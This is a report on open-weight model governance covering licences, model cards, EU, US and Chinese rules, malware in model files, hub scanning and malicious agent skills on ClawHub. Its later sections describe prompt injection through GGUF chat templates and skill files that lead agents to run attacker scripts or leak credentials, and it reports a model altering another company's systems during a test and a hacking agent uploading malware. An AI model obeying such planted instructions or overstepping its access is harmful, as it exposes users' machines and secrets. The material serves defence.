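Merging creates another problem because a merged model can inherit conflicting terms. Among 3,304 merges where at least one parent had a restrictive licence, modifiers gave a permissive licence to 6.6% of those whose parents' terms conflicted and 4.5% of those whose parents were all restrictive. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain some of it. Neglect seems to be a much bigger problem than people deliberately loosening the terms.

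Ordinary software preserves licence restrictions somewhat better than models do. Xu and colleagues looked at packages in Python's public library that depend, directly or through others, on packages with the GPL, a licence that requires derivative works to carry the same terms. They scored each licence from 0 for permissive to 1 for the strictest. The average fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, but then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. They attribute this to software packages listing their dependencies in a form that computers can read. That explanation is reasonable, but the measures used for software and models differ, and the first step weakened restrictions about as much in software as in models.

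A hub could fill in some missing licences itself. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, the hub copied the strictest licence among a model's ancestors onto any model without one. Doing this for half of the affected models did not move the horizon, because one missing licence makes the licensing of every model derived from it uncertain. Many families also had no recognisable licence anywhere, so there was nothing to copy. Requiring every model to have a licence, and treating a model as restricted if none of its ancestors had one, worked better. With 75% enforcement, the horizon moved from 7 steps to an average of about 20.

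Part of that improvement comes from the definition of success, which counts any label as an answer, even a wrong one. A hub that marked an unlicensed model as restricted would be inventing terms that the model's maker never chose. Copying the licence of a known parent model is easier to defend and would help a good deal in the early generations, where most derivatives are.

### What model cards say about misuse

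Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and others at Google proposed in 2019, are not binding. A card's maker decides what to include, the reader can ignore it, and only a hub that requires certain information can enforce anything about it. Almost every popular model now has a card, including 498 of the 500 that Chae and colleagues examined. They found safety-related information in 376 of the cards.

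Their counts of model cards that mention particular dangers must be too high, perhaps much too high. They searched the cards for words from lists based on a US government risk framework, and found terms from the information security list in 288 models' cards and terms from the list on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256. The word "capabilities" is on both lists, so a card that uses it to promote a model counts as mentioning both hacking and weapons.

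The cards' contents are a better guide than the keywords. Many warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what the developer tested, how the model failed or what kind of request made it fail. A reader can't use this to decide whether the model is safe for a particular product. How thorough a card was depended on who made the model, not on how popular it was. Cards from Meta and Google included more safety terms, and those for Alibaba's Qwen included fewer.

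*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) sorted what developers wrote about use into three themes: uses outside a model's intended scope (counted 87 times), malicious use (82) and terms of use such as licences, laws and policies (41). Developers warned, for example, against using a model in safety-critical systems, without human supervision, or in a finished product when it was only meant for research. They referred to actual terms about half as often as they warned about malicious use.

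Even a good model card may be out of date after two or three modifications. Cards tend to get shorter with each modification, and a faithful copy can still mislead. If Heron's card reports that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a modifier copies that figure into the card for a fine-tuned version without retesting, nobody has checked whether it holds for the new version.

### Cards that carry duties forward

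Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for each model that first lists the earlier models it was built from. The list includes any model whose output the developer used as training data, because a model can acquire another model's behavior without containing any of its weights. The card then records how the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, how it behaved when testers tried to misuse it, and what nobody has tested.

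The last part of the template applies to anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model. They must update or replace the card because the original test results cover only the original release. Under the template, they should keep the ancestry section and add their own changes, mark which older sections still hold, and repeat at least a few important safety tests. This rule is sensible because it lets modifiers reuse a developer's work without presenting old test results as their own.

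A rule on a model card still has no legal force, so Chae and colleagues also rewrote the Apache 2.0 licence to support it. Their version replaces the copyright notice with a model card and attaches a use policy. It also covers model outputs and training data, which ordinary software licences leave out. Anyone who passed the model on would presumably have to keep the card, as they now have to keep the notices. But the same doubts about copyright would apply to this licence as to the others, and its use policy means it would not be strictly open source.

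The full card, with nine parts and dozens of boxes to tick, is also far too long for most volunteers. The developers Tang and colleagues interviewed often doubted that even much simpler documentation was worthwhile, and Chae and colleagues recognise that long disclosures can crowd out useful ones. A volunteer who compresses a model could cover most of what matters in three lines that name the parent model, describe the change and list the tests they repeated.

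Both groups of researchers also want records that persist without anyone's effort. Xu and colleagues suggest a registry run by the hub, or licence information embedded in the weights. Chae and colleagues suggest signing cards cryptographically and having hubs pass on ancestry automatically. A signature can prove that nobody has altered a card, but it doesn't stop a modifier from omitting the card. A registry could still record the parent model then, if the modifier discloses it or the hub can detect it. None of these tools is ready for hub-wide use.

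### Europe's rules for open models

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on these questions, puts most duties on a model's "provider". The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and makes it available in the EU under their own name, even for free. A laboratory that uploads its model to a hub is the provider, even if the laboratory is based outside the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the details.

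The duties apply to general-purpose models. The Commission usually counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings much heavier duties. The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer operations in that category if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

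Open-source developers get partial exemptions:

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Give information to those who build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
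| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Not required | Required |

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights along with information about its design and how to use it, and must not charge for the model. The licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model. It cannot ban commercial use or require large companies to obtain a separate licence.

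The Commission allows more safety restrictions than the Open Source Initiative does. Its guidelines let a licence forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly single anyone out. A carefully written responsible AI licence could therefore count as open source under the Act but not under the Initiative's definition. Developers could also verify the identity of people downloading a model without necessarily losing the exemptions, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country.

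The exemptions remove the duty to inform developers who build on a model, which seems odd when the aim is to pass safety information on. The Commission reasons that open models are already transparent. An exempt developer must still publish the model's capabilities and limitations, and a decent model card would cover this. *Beyond the Binary* reports that a voluntary EU code of practice goes further by encouraging developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

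These rules put little burden on people who modify a model. A modifier becomes a provider only if their changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If Heron took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a modifier could use up to 10^24 without taking on a provider's duties. Above that limit, they would have to document only their own changes, unless the original posed systemic risk, in which case they would also take on the heavier duties.

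Removing safeguards takes far less computing than the limit. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, the longest attack used about 300 million tokens on models originally trained on 550 billion. That is roughly 0.05% of the original training, or about 1/600 of the limit, and removing ordinary refusals takes much less computing still. A rule based on computing therefore covers a company that retrains a model at great expense to improve its Portuguese, but not a hobbyist who makes a dangerous model answer any request.

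Because the one-third figure is only an indication, a regulator could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk, however little computing it takes. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as the condition itself and says that most fine-tuning will not trigger a provider's duties. Neither the FAQ nor the document that sets the one-third figure is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

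The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to take one off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw an open model would affect only the provider's own page. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers if those discussions fail. An application builder who thinks a developer has broken the rules can also complain to the AI Office.

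A new EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, as the journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The ban targets the harm itself, regardless of how much computing anyone used. But the Act distinguishes between models and the systems people build with them, so the ban fits a website that offers such images better than someone who publishes only the weights.

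### The United States

American federal law imposes no general duty to test a model before publishing its weights. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House showed leading AI companies how the reviews would work. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relying on American reports, says the process is voluntary and applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt for now, though the government may review them later if they become much more capable.

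Accounts of the exemption differ. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also describes it as covering open-weight models made by American companies, while *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) stresses the models' lower cost. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so developers outside the meetings could not check whether it applied to them.

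MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption is a mistake and reads it as covering Chinese models too in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's internal systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he thinks the newer model should not be exempt from review just because the public will be able to download it.

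Reviewers can test what an open model can do after somebody has removed its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result would still apply after the first modification, which answers the common objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers this objection less convincingly, by arguing that people can get around a closed model's safeguards too and that this is no reason to leave them out.

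He also wants the government to be able to ban models that fail. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding people, since anyone abroad could still download the weights. MacCarthy replies that American law can apply to the hubs that distribute models and the cloud companies that run them, and that ordinary companies would avoid an illegal model even if criminals did not. A ban would reduce use, as he claims, but a determined attacker needs only one copy and some rented machines. He admits that American law can't easily be enforced against companies and customers elsewhere, and suggests working with China.

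Bills before Congress would let the government evaluate the most advanced models and block dangerous ones, but none had become law by early December 2026. California's law on frontier AI requires companies with annual revenues over $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Chae and colleagues note that few models have used that much computation, and all the known ones are closed.

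California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to binding people who modify a model. It requires developers to build in a feature that adds hidden marks identifying content as AI-generated, and their licences must require others to keep it working. A developer who learns that a licensee has disabled the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the duty to stop is in the statute, it may hold even if a court doubts the licence. But the developer has to know who disabled the feature, and people can still run the copies on their computers after their licence is revoked.

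### China

China's government has promoted open models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), which adds that limits may now be necessary. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before the speech, and within a day K3 had overtaken Anthropic's best available model on a widely watched coding leaderboard.

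TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, addresses open-source communities in version 3.0 of its AI safety framework. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI applied to services offered to the public in China and excluded organisations that developed models without offering such a service. That put the main legal burden on application builders, who can at least see how people use the model.

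### What reaches an anonymous volunteer

Hardly any of these duties apply in practice to the volunteer who compresses Heron and uploads it under a username. The licence may apply in principle, but to enforce it the laboratory would have to identify the volunteer and persuade a court that it owns the weights. Only courtesy or a hub's rules would make the volunteer copy the model card. Compressing a model uses far too little computing to make someone a provider under the AI Act. The Act's definition of supplying a model also requires a commercial activity, so it may not cover a true hobbyist at all, though it does cover a company that gives its model away.

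Laws against specific harms have a better chance of affecting what the volunteer does. Prosecutors have charged people who used AI to make sexual images of children, and the laws against this apply to hobbyists as much as to companies. But prosecutors still have to identify the person. A hub can remove a page without knowing who posted it, so its rules are more likely than any licence or statute to affect the volunteer's behaviour.

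Most volunteers who leave out a licence, however, do so because the upload page lets them, not because they are trying to avoid anything. If the hub filled in the parent's licence and linked to its card, they would have to delete that information deliberately, and few people who only wanted a smaller Heron would bother.

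## Keeping malicious code out of model files

Only an attacker wants malicious code in the smaller Heron, so keeping it out is mostly a technical problem. The software that loads a model often runs code that came with it, even though the model looks like passive data, such as a photograph.

### Why loading a model can run code

Pickle, the oldest of the common formats, is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to train models, has long used it to save weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call other functions on the computer, including ones that delete files or contact a remote server. Opening a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's instructions before anyone uses the model. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) note in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code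 Execution* that attackers have used such files to steal credentials and to open reverse shells, which let them type commands on the victim's machine.

Code can also come in separate files beside the weights. A laboratory that invents a new kind of layer has to supply the Python code for running it, or every user would have to write that code again. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models, this code runs only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. It then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. That is a small minority, since Hugging Face alone held about 2.1 million models at the time, but many people have become used to turning the setting on for reputable models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which Siddiq and colleagues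 give as an example.

Hobbyists mostly use a third format, GGUF, which puts everything needed to run a model into one file. Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, says the compressed models people share in this format are 50 to 75% smaller than the originals. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, which run GGUF models on home computers, don't execute Python from the file. But the file includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Pillar Security warned in July 2025 that a template can give the model instructions that never appear in the chat window.

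An attacker can also append a complete virus to a GGUF file without changing how the model behaves, because the beginning of the file records where the weights end and the programs that load it ignore anything after that point. In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported the first known attacks on the hub to use these weaknesses. Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, found them in five repositories belonging to two accounts.

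The account Mir2k hid a Windows program in the spare space of two models. Their templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of commands that would unpack and start the program if a user copied and ran it. The other account, timdedid, targeted people who connect a model to an AI agent. When a message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. In both cases, loading the model did no harm, and the attack worked only if a person ran the commands or an agent followed the instruction.

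| What a downloaded model can contain | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions that run when the weights load | Yes | No | No |
| Separate Python files | Yes | Yes | Yes, but programs such as llama.cpp don't run them |
| A chat template | In a separate file | In a separate file | Inside the model file |
| Unread space at the end | Yes, but an attacker has no need of it | No | Yes |
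| Harmful behaviour trained into the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Safetensors, the format Hugging Face developed to replace pickle, stores only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. A program can read it without executing anything, and the standard loader rejects a file if the weights it declares don't fill it exactly. This removes the first and fourth dangers in the table but leaves the others. A repository with safe weights can still contain a malicious Python file, and no format prevents backdoors. Researchers have trained models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave when compressed into GGUF.

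### Safer formats

Whoever publishes a model chooses its format, and switching to safetensors takes little effort. Safetensors has become a norm in a community that has resisted or neglected many others, such as detailed model cards and licences that restrict use. Unlike those, it protects the builder who uses it. It also loads quickly, which is a reason to use it regardless of security. Perhaps most important, Hugging Face's libraries now save models in safetensors by default, so many builders adopted it without deciding to.

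Knowing about the danger helped less than changing the default format. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that developers who discuss the formats online understand that pickle is risky. Hugging Face built a tool that converts an existing model to safetensors and sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner only has to accept. The study found that 83.5% of these requests remained unmerged. Some of the owners had presumably lost interest in their old models, but the default for new files still achieved far more than asking people to fix the old ones.

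Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (2025), a project to make pickle files safer to load, found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face used the format, and that monthly downloads of pickle models were rising. Repositories that offered only safetensors or GGUF had few downloads by comparison. These figures somewhat overstate the exposure, because many repositories offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors, and someone who downloads from one of them may never open the pickle file, although software that still requests the pickle version will get it.

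The conversion service has also been a weak point. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers found a way to impersonate the bot that sends the service's pull requests. An owner who trusted the bot might have accepted a malicious change as a security improvement.

### Safer defaults when loading

The maintainers of a few libraries can protect people even when they download unsafe files. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default refused pickle instructions that it doesn't need to rebuild weights. Transformers doesn't run custom code unless the user allows it, and it runs chat templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that can't reach the rest of the computer. Most users don't have to do anything to benefit. The restrictions do cause problems for people with unusual models. *PickleBall* found that restrictive loading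 failed for 15% of popular pickle models, and some people who use such models will turn the protection off.

In November 2026, an AI agent built for hacking published a fake Llama model that tried to steal credentials through pickle files, a chat template and custom Python code, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The security company JFrog traced the attack to the agent, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but could not identify the person directing it. Safe defaults can stop all three methods. PyTorch's default blocks the pickle files, and the sandbox in Transformers blocks the template, though some other server software runs templates without a sandbox. The custom code works only if the user has allowed it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its operator's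 password and access key.

Many users allow custom code. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) relays an October report by the security company Pluto Security of 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics chips. If a user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, a hidden program started before the model loaded and used the server to mine cryptocurrency. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

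The repositories were downloaded more than 32,000 times, but 28,412 of those downloads were of a single repository that contained no model. Pluto Security warns that downloads are not the same as infections. Its estimate that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download, supports this.

The custom-code setting failed in another way in 2026, when researchers found flaws that let code run even though the user had left the setting off. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three such flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models, which people download about seven million times a month. The library checked for custom code before loading the files, so code that appeared only during loading escaped the check. In one variant, an attacker had to alter the repository during a gap of about 0.3 seconds.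 An attacker could not realistically time this to hit a chosen victim, but people download a popular model often enough that some downloads would fall in the gap.

The security firm Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March. On 1 May, Hugging Face released a corrected version that checks for custom code at the point where the code would load.

Transformers had a similar flaw, which Pluto Security reported in February. A single malicious entry in a model's configuration file could make the library run an attacker's code. The flaw affected versions from 4.56.0 onwards, according to SecurityBrief US. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 on 4 March, three months before the public disclosure in June. The delay gave builders time to update before attackers learned of the flaw. But a builder who didn't know about it had no special reason to hurry, and updating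 a library can break a working project. Until the disclosure, someone using an affected version could follow all the usual advice and still be vulnerable.

Düzgün notes that no program warns users when a GGUF file contains extra data after the weights, although the file records where the weights should end. The maintainers of llama.cpp and similar programs could easily fix this by rejecting or flagging such files, as safetensors loaders do, while allowing harmless padding.

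### Scanning on the hub

Scanning by the host protects even people who have never heard of pickle. It requires computing power and staff to review the results. Hugging Face uses several scanners, including tools from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI, but attackers have repeatedly got past them.

In February 2025, ReversingLabs found two pickle models on Hugging Face that would have opened reverse shells. According to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, the platform's scanner missed them because the attackers had used an unusual kind of compression. A year later, an ordinary pickle file also went unflagged. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository that contained a 10.2 KB pickle file and no real weights. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and every scanner on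 the platform had either found no issue or not yet scanned it.

Custom code is harder to judge than pickle because ordinary Python has many legitimate uses. In the fake Qwen2 campaign, the scanners searched for known malware and dangerous formats and did not detect what the Python files would do. Pluto Security found the first group only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. The agent that JFrog tracked published a second model five hours after its failed test. This model had no weights and therefore no pickle file to scan, and the hub gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day, and JFrog found no victims.

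Hugging Face's malware scan is also limited to files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), and a model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per parameter. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert about the files Düzgün found. The virus in one of the Mir2k models was compressed, which hid the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

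A hub can catch this trick by reading only the beginning of a GGUF file, calculating how long the file should be, and comparing that with its actual length. Templates are short enough to check in full, and Düzgün's scan examined 572,184 of them. A hub could also compare a derivative model's template with its parent's, since compressing a model is seldom a reason to change the template, although volunteers sometimes fix mistakes in one.

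A scanner would have to check templates again after every change. Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced the templates on the 26th. A scan that looked only at templates, and only at upload, would have passed both models.

### When most alarms are false

Scanners also accuse harmless files. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and identified five as malicious, with 2,428 downloads between them by the next day. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, adds that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. Suppose a scanner catches all five bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The number of false alarms is:

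(226,310 − 5) × 0.001 ≈ 226

Only five of the 231 alerts, about 2%, would be real. The scanner would correctly clear 99.9% of harmless repositories but still wrongly flag 45 of them for every malicious one it caught. For half of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless repository in 45,000.

The false alarms are manageable because a company of Hugging Face's size could review all 231 alerts by hand. At 15 minutes per alert, that would take a trained person about 58 hours. The danger comes from acting on alerts automatically. Deleting every flagged repository would mostly punish honest volunteers, and visitors who saw warnings on hundreds of harmless models would learn to ignore them. A second check of a different kind would help, such as running the file on an isolated machine and watching what it does. If that check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, and its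 mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, only two or three of the 226 false alarms would remain.

The hub could also check repositories more closely where attacks are more likely. All five repositories advertised models without safeguards. By early March 2026, 10a Labs had counted 8,164 repackaged copies of such models. If the five had been hidden among that many, the same scanner would have raised about eight false alarms, and 38% of its alerts would have been real. There are probably more copies now, which would lower the percentage, and attackers could stop using the word "uncensored". Closer checks would still benefit the people who download these models, whatever the hub's operators think of the models.

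Even a person can find an alert hard to judge. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user reports a tiny GGUF file as suspicious. Its maker replies that it is a clearly labelled demonstration of a bug, made so that others can fix it, and the user apologises. But some test files are dangerous to load. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* suggests that security researchers may have made many of the malicious models found in an earlier scan of the hub, including one that tried to open a reverse shell. A hub can reasonably restrict such a file without accusing its maker of a crime, because the file can harm someone who loads it by accident, whatever its maker intended.

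The five malicious repositories Düzgün reports are also only those this scan could detect. It looked for poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so it would not have caught the custom Python code in the fake Qwen2 models or a backdoor trained into the weights. Suppose 50 of the GGUF repositories were malicious and the scanner still caught only five. About 2% of its alerts would still be real, but the other 45 malicious repositories would stay online with a clean result.

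### Checking who published a file

Because scanners miss some malicious code, people also rely on a publisher's reputation, which attackers exploit by imitating trusted publishers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that reproduced the original model card almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The attacker probably inflated both numbers, so they are a poor measure of how many people were infected, but the case shows that a model's popularity is poor evidence of who made it.

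Hubs can verify that an account belongs to the company it names, and users can follow a link from the developer's own website instead of searching by name. KIberblick recommends checking both the account and how long it has been active. Mir2k was a new account that had already created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected soon, such as "Qwen4-27B".

A model's name is reliable only while the same person controls it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that an attacker could take over the names of deleted or transferred models. Software that fetched a model by its old name would then receive the attacker's version. The team showed that this could affect model catalogues run by Microsoft and Google, as well as thousands of open-source projects. A hub can prevent this by never letting anyone reuse a name. Builders can protect themselves by pinning, which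 means telling their software to fetch one exact version of a model. If somebody else takes over the name, that version no longer exists there and the download fails. Pinning would also close the 0.3-second gap in Diffusers, because both requests would fetch the same version.

Cryptographic signing gives stronger evidence of where a file came from than an account name does. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since. This catches tampering on a copy of the site or in a company's internal storage. It also works for anonymous publishers, because a volunteer known only by a username can still prove that today's file comes from the same person as last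 year's.

Publishers have to keep their keys safe, and users' software has to check signatures automatically, since few people would do it by hand. A signature doesn't show that the file is harmless. Mir2k could have signed its virus. Someone who steals a trusted developer's key can also sign a malicious file, and the campaign that JFrog uncovered was meant to steal credentials.

Signatures also don't carry over to modified versions of a model. The laboratory that trained Heron can sign its own weights, but compressing them changes the file, so the signature no longer matches. The volunteer who compressed them can sign the new file, but that signature proves only that the volunteer made it. The laboratory could avoid much of this problem by publishing and signing compressed versions, which costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Most people who wanted a smaller Heron then wouldn't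 need to trust a stranger.

Hashes are useful even without signatures. KIberblick compared hashes to find one of timdedid's models in Ollama's separate model library, without downloading the model. Changing a single byte would have prevented a match.

### Loading models in isolation

Isolation limits the damage if other defenses fail. Whoever runs the model loads it in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, or in a virtual machine, which separates it more thoroughly by giving it its own operating system. If the environment holds no passwords or private files, malicious code has little to steal. This setup is routine for companies with their own engineers. Hobbyists have to learn unfamiliar tools and get the graphics chip working inside the isolated environment, so most will probably not bother unless the program they already use sets up the isolation for them.

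Containers are not always strong enough. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models later published a version with a script that could break out of its container and take over the host server. Hugging Face had a more serious failure in July 2026, when a malicious dataset ran code in its own data-processing system. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the attackers stole cloud credentials and moved on to other groups of servers. The company found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets. Isolating the first machine would have helped much more if it had held no credentials that worked elsewhere.

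Restricting network access makes theft harder, but administrators have to choose the allowed sites carefully. The agent that JFrog tracked sent stolen data to its own repository on Hugging Face, so even a server permitted to contact only Hugging Face would have let the data out. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

People who let an AI agent run commands have to isolate the agent as well as the model, or timdedid's template could still make the agent harm the rest of their computer. Isolation would not protect a user who copied Mir2k's command out of the chat window and ran it on their own machine.

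## Vetting agent add-ons and outside contributions

The attacker timdedid hid an instruction in a model's chat template and relied on an AI agent to carry it out. Agents also follow downloaded instructions when their users install agent skills, which are bundles of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent a new task. Open-source projects also accept work from strangers through pull requests. Someone has to check that all this material is safe, but there is far more of it than volunteers can read.

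### Why skills are harder to check than packages

A skill is usually a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md, which explains in plain language how to do something, such as summarise a video. The agent reads the file and acts on it. A reviewer can search the code of an ordinary software package for functions that open password files or contact unknown servers, but in a skill, one plain-language sentence can have the same effect. An instruction to include the settings file in every error report contains no code and looks almost helpful, but an agent that follows it may send its owner's passwords to a stranger. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues note in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* that people can write such attacks without knowing how to program.

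People connect agents to their email, files and password managers, and Unit 42 points out that nothing stops an installed skill from using that access. A malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, without exploiting any flaw.

Blocking every skill that could do damage would remove most of them, including useful ones such as a weather skill that has to contact a weather service. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched the text of 64,324 skills and found signs that 85% used at least one sensitive ability. About 58% appeared to run commands and 57% to use the network. These figures are rough because the search mostly matched words and patterns. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) concludes that a reviewer has to consider what a skill is for, what it discloses and where it sends data, as well as any code it contains.

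Even a correct review can go out of date if the add-on later changes. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offered a skill that replaced its own instructions every few hours with whatever was on Moltbook's website. Whoever controlled that website could change the behaviour of every user's agent without any reviewer seeing the change.

### The attack on ClawHub

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, became very popular in early 2026. Its users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing there required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

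Around the end of January, Oren Yomtov of Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on the site. His OpenClaw agent helped examine them, and he validated every finding himself. Koi reported 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the registry, and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The ClawHavoc skills looked professional and claimed to do popular things, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Their instructions told the user to install another program first. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac it was a command to paste into the terminal, which fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. The skill itself contained only a link and English text, so scanning its files for known viruses would have found nothing.

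This trick was by far the most common. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub and found a fake prerequisite in 607 of them. A registry could have stopped most of these by holding back any skill that told users to install an unfamiliar program, at least until attackers changed their method. Some attackers were already using other methods. Two of the skills Koi found really did search a betting site, but a line hidden deep in the working code gave the attacker control of the user's computer.

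In a second audit, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned every skill on ClawHub and the 100 most used on another registry, skills.sh. They used fixed rules together with language models that judged each skill. Of 3,984 skills, 534 (13.4%) had at least one critical problem, meaning a hidden instruction, malicious code or a suspicious download. The researchers then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious.

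The 13.4% is therefore the share of skills the scanner flagged, and only about a seventh of those were confirmed attacks. All 76 confirmed attacks set off the detector for malicious code, but this is weak evidence about how many attacks the scanner missed, because the researchers looked for malicious skills only among those it had flagged. The headline of Snyk's (2026) first announcement cited 1,467 malicious payloads, but in the full report that is the number of skills with a less serious problem, such as careless handling of passwords.

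Koi had found 824 malicious skills by 16 February, but the security company Antiy had already attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts by 5 February, so they must have counted different things. The number of accounts is more useful to a registry than either total. One account had published 677 of the 1,184 skills. If ClawHub had limited new accounts to three skills each in their first month, few honest newcomers would have noticed, but the twelve accounts could have published only 36 skills. The attackers would have needed 395 accounts to publish all 1,184.

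### What ClawHub changed

OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills within days of the disclosure, according to Secure Blink. By June, ClawHub also showed results from three automatic scanners. One uses a language model, one analyses code without running it, and the third, VirusTotal, combines verdicts from many antivirus companies.

Reporting works only if people look at the skills. By 22 June the registry had 65,175 skills, and 78% of them had no stars or comments. At least eight skills that Snyk had confirmed as malicious were still available when it published its report.

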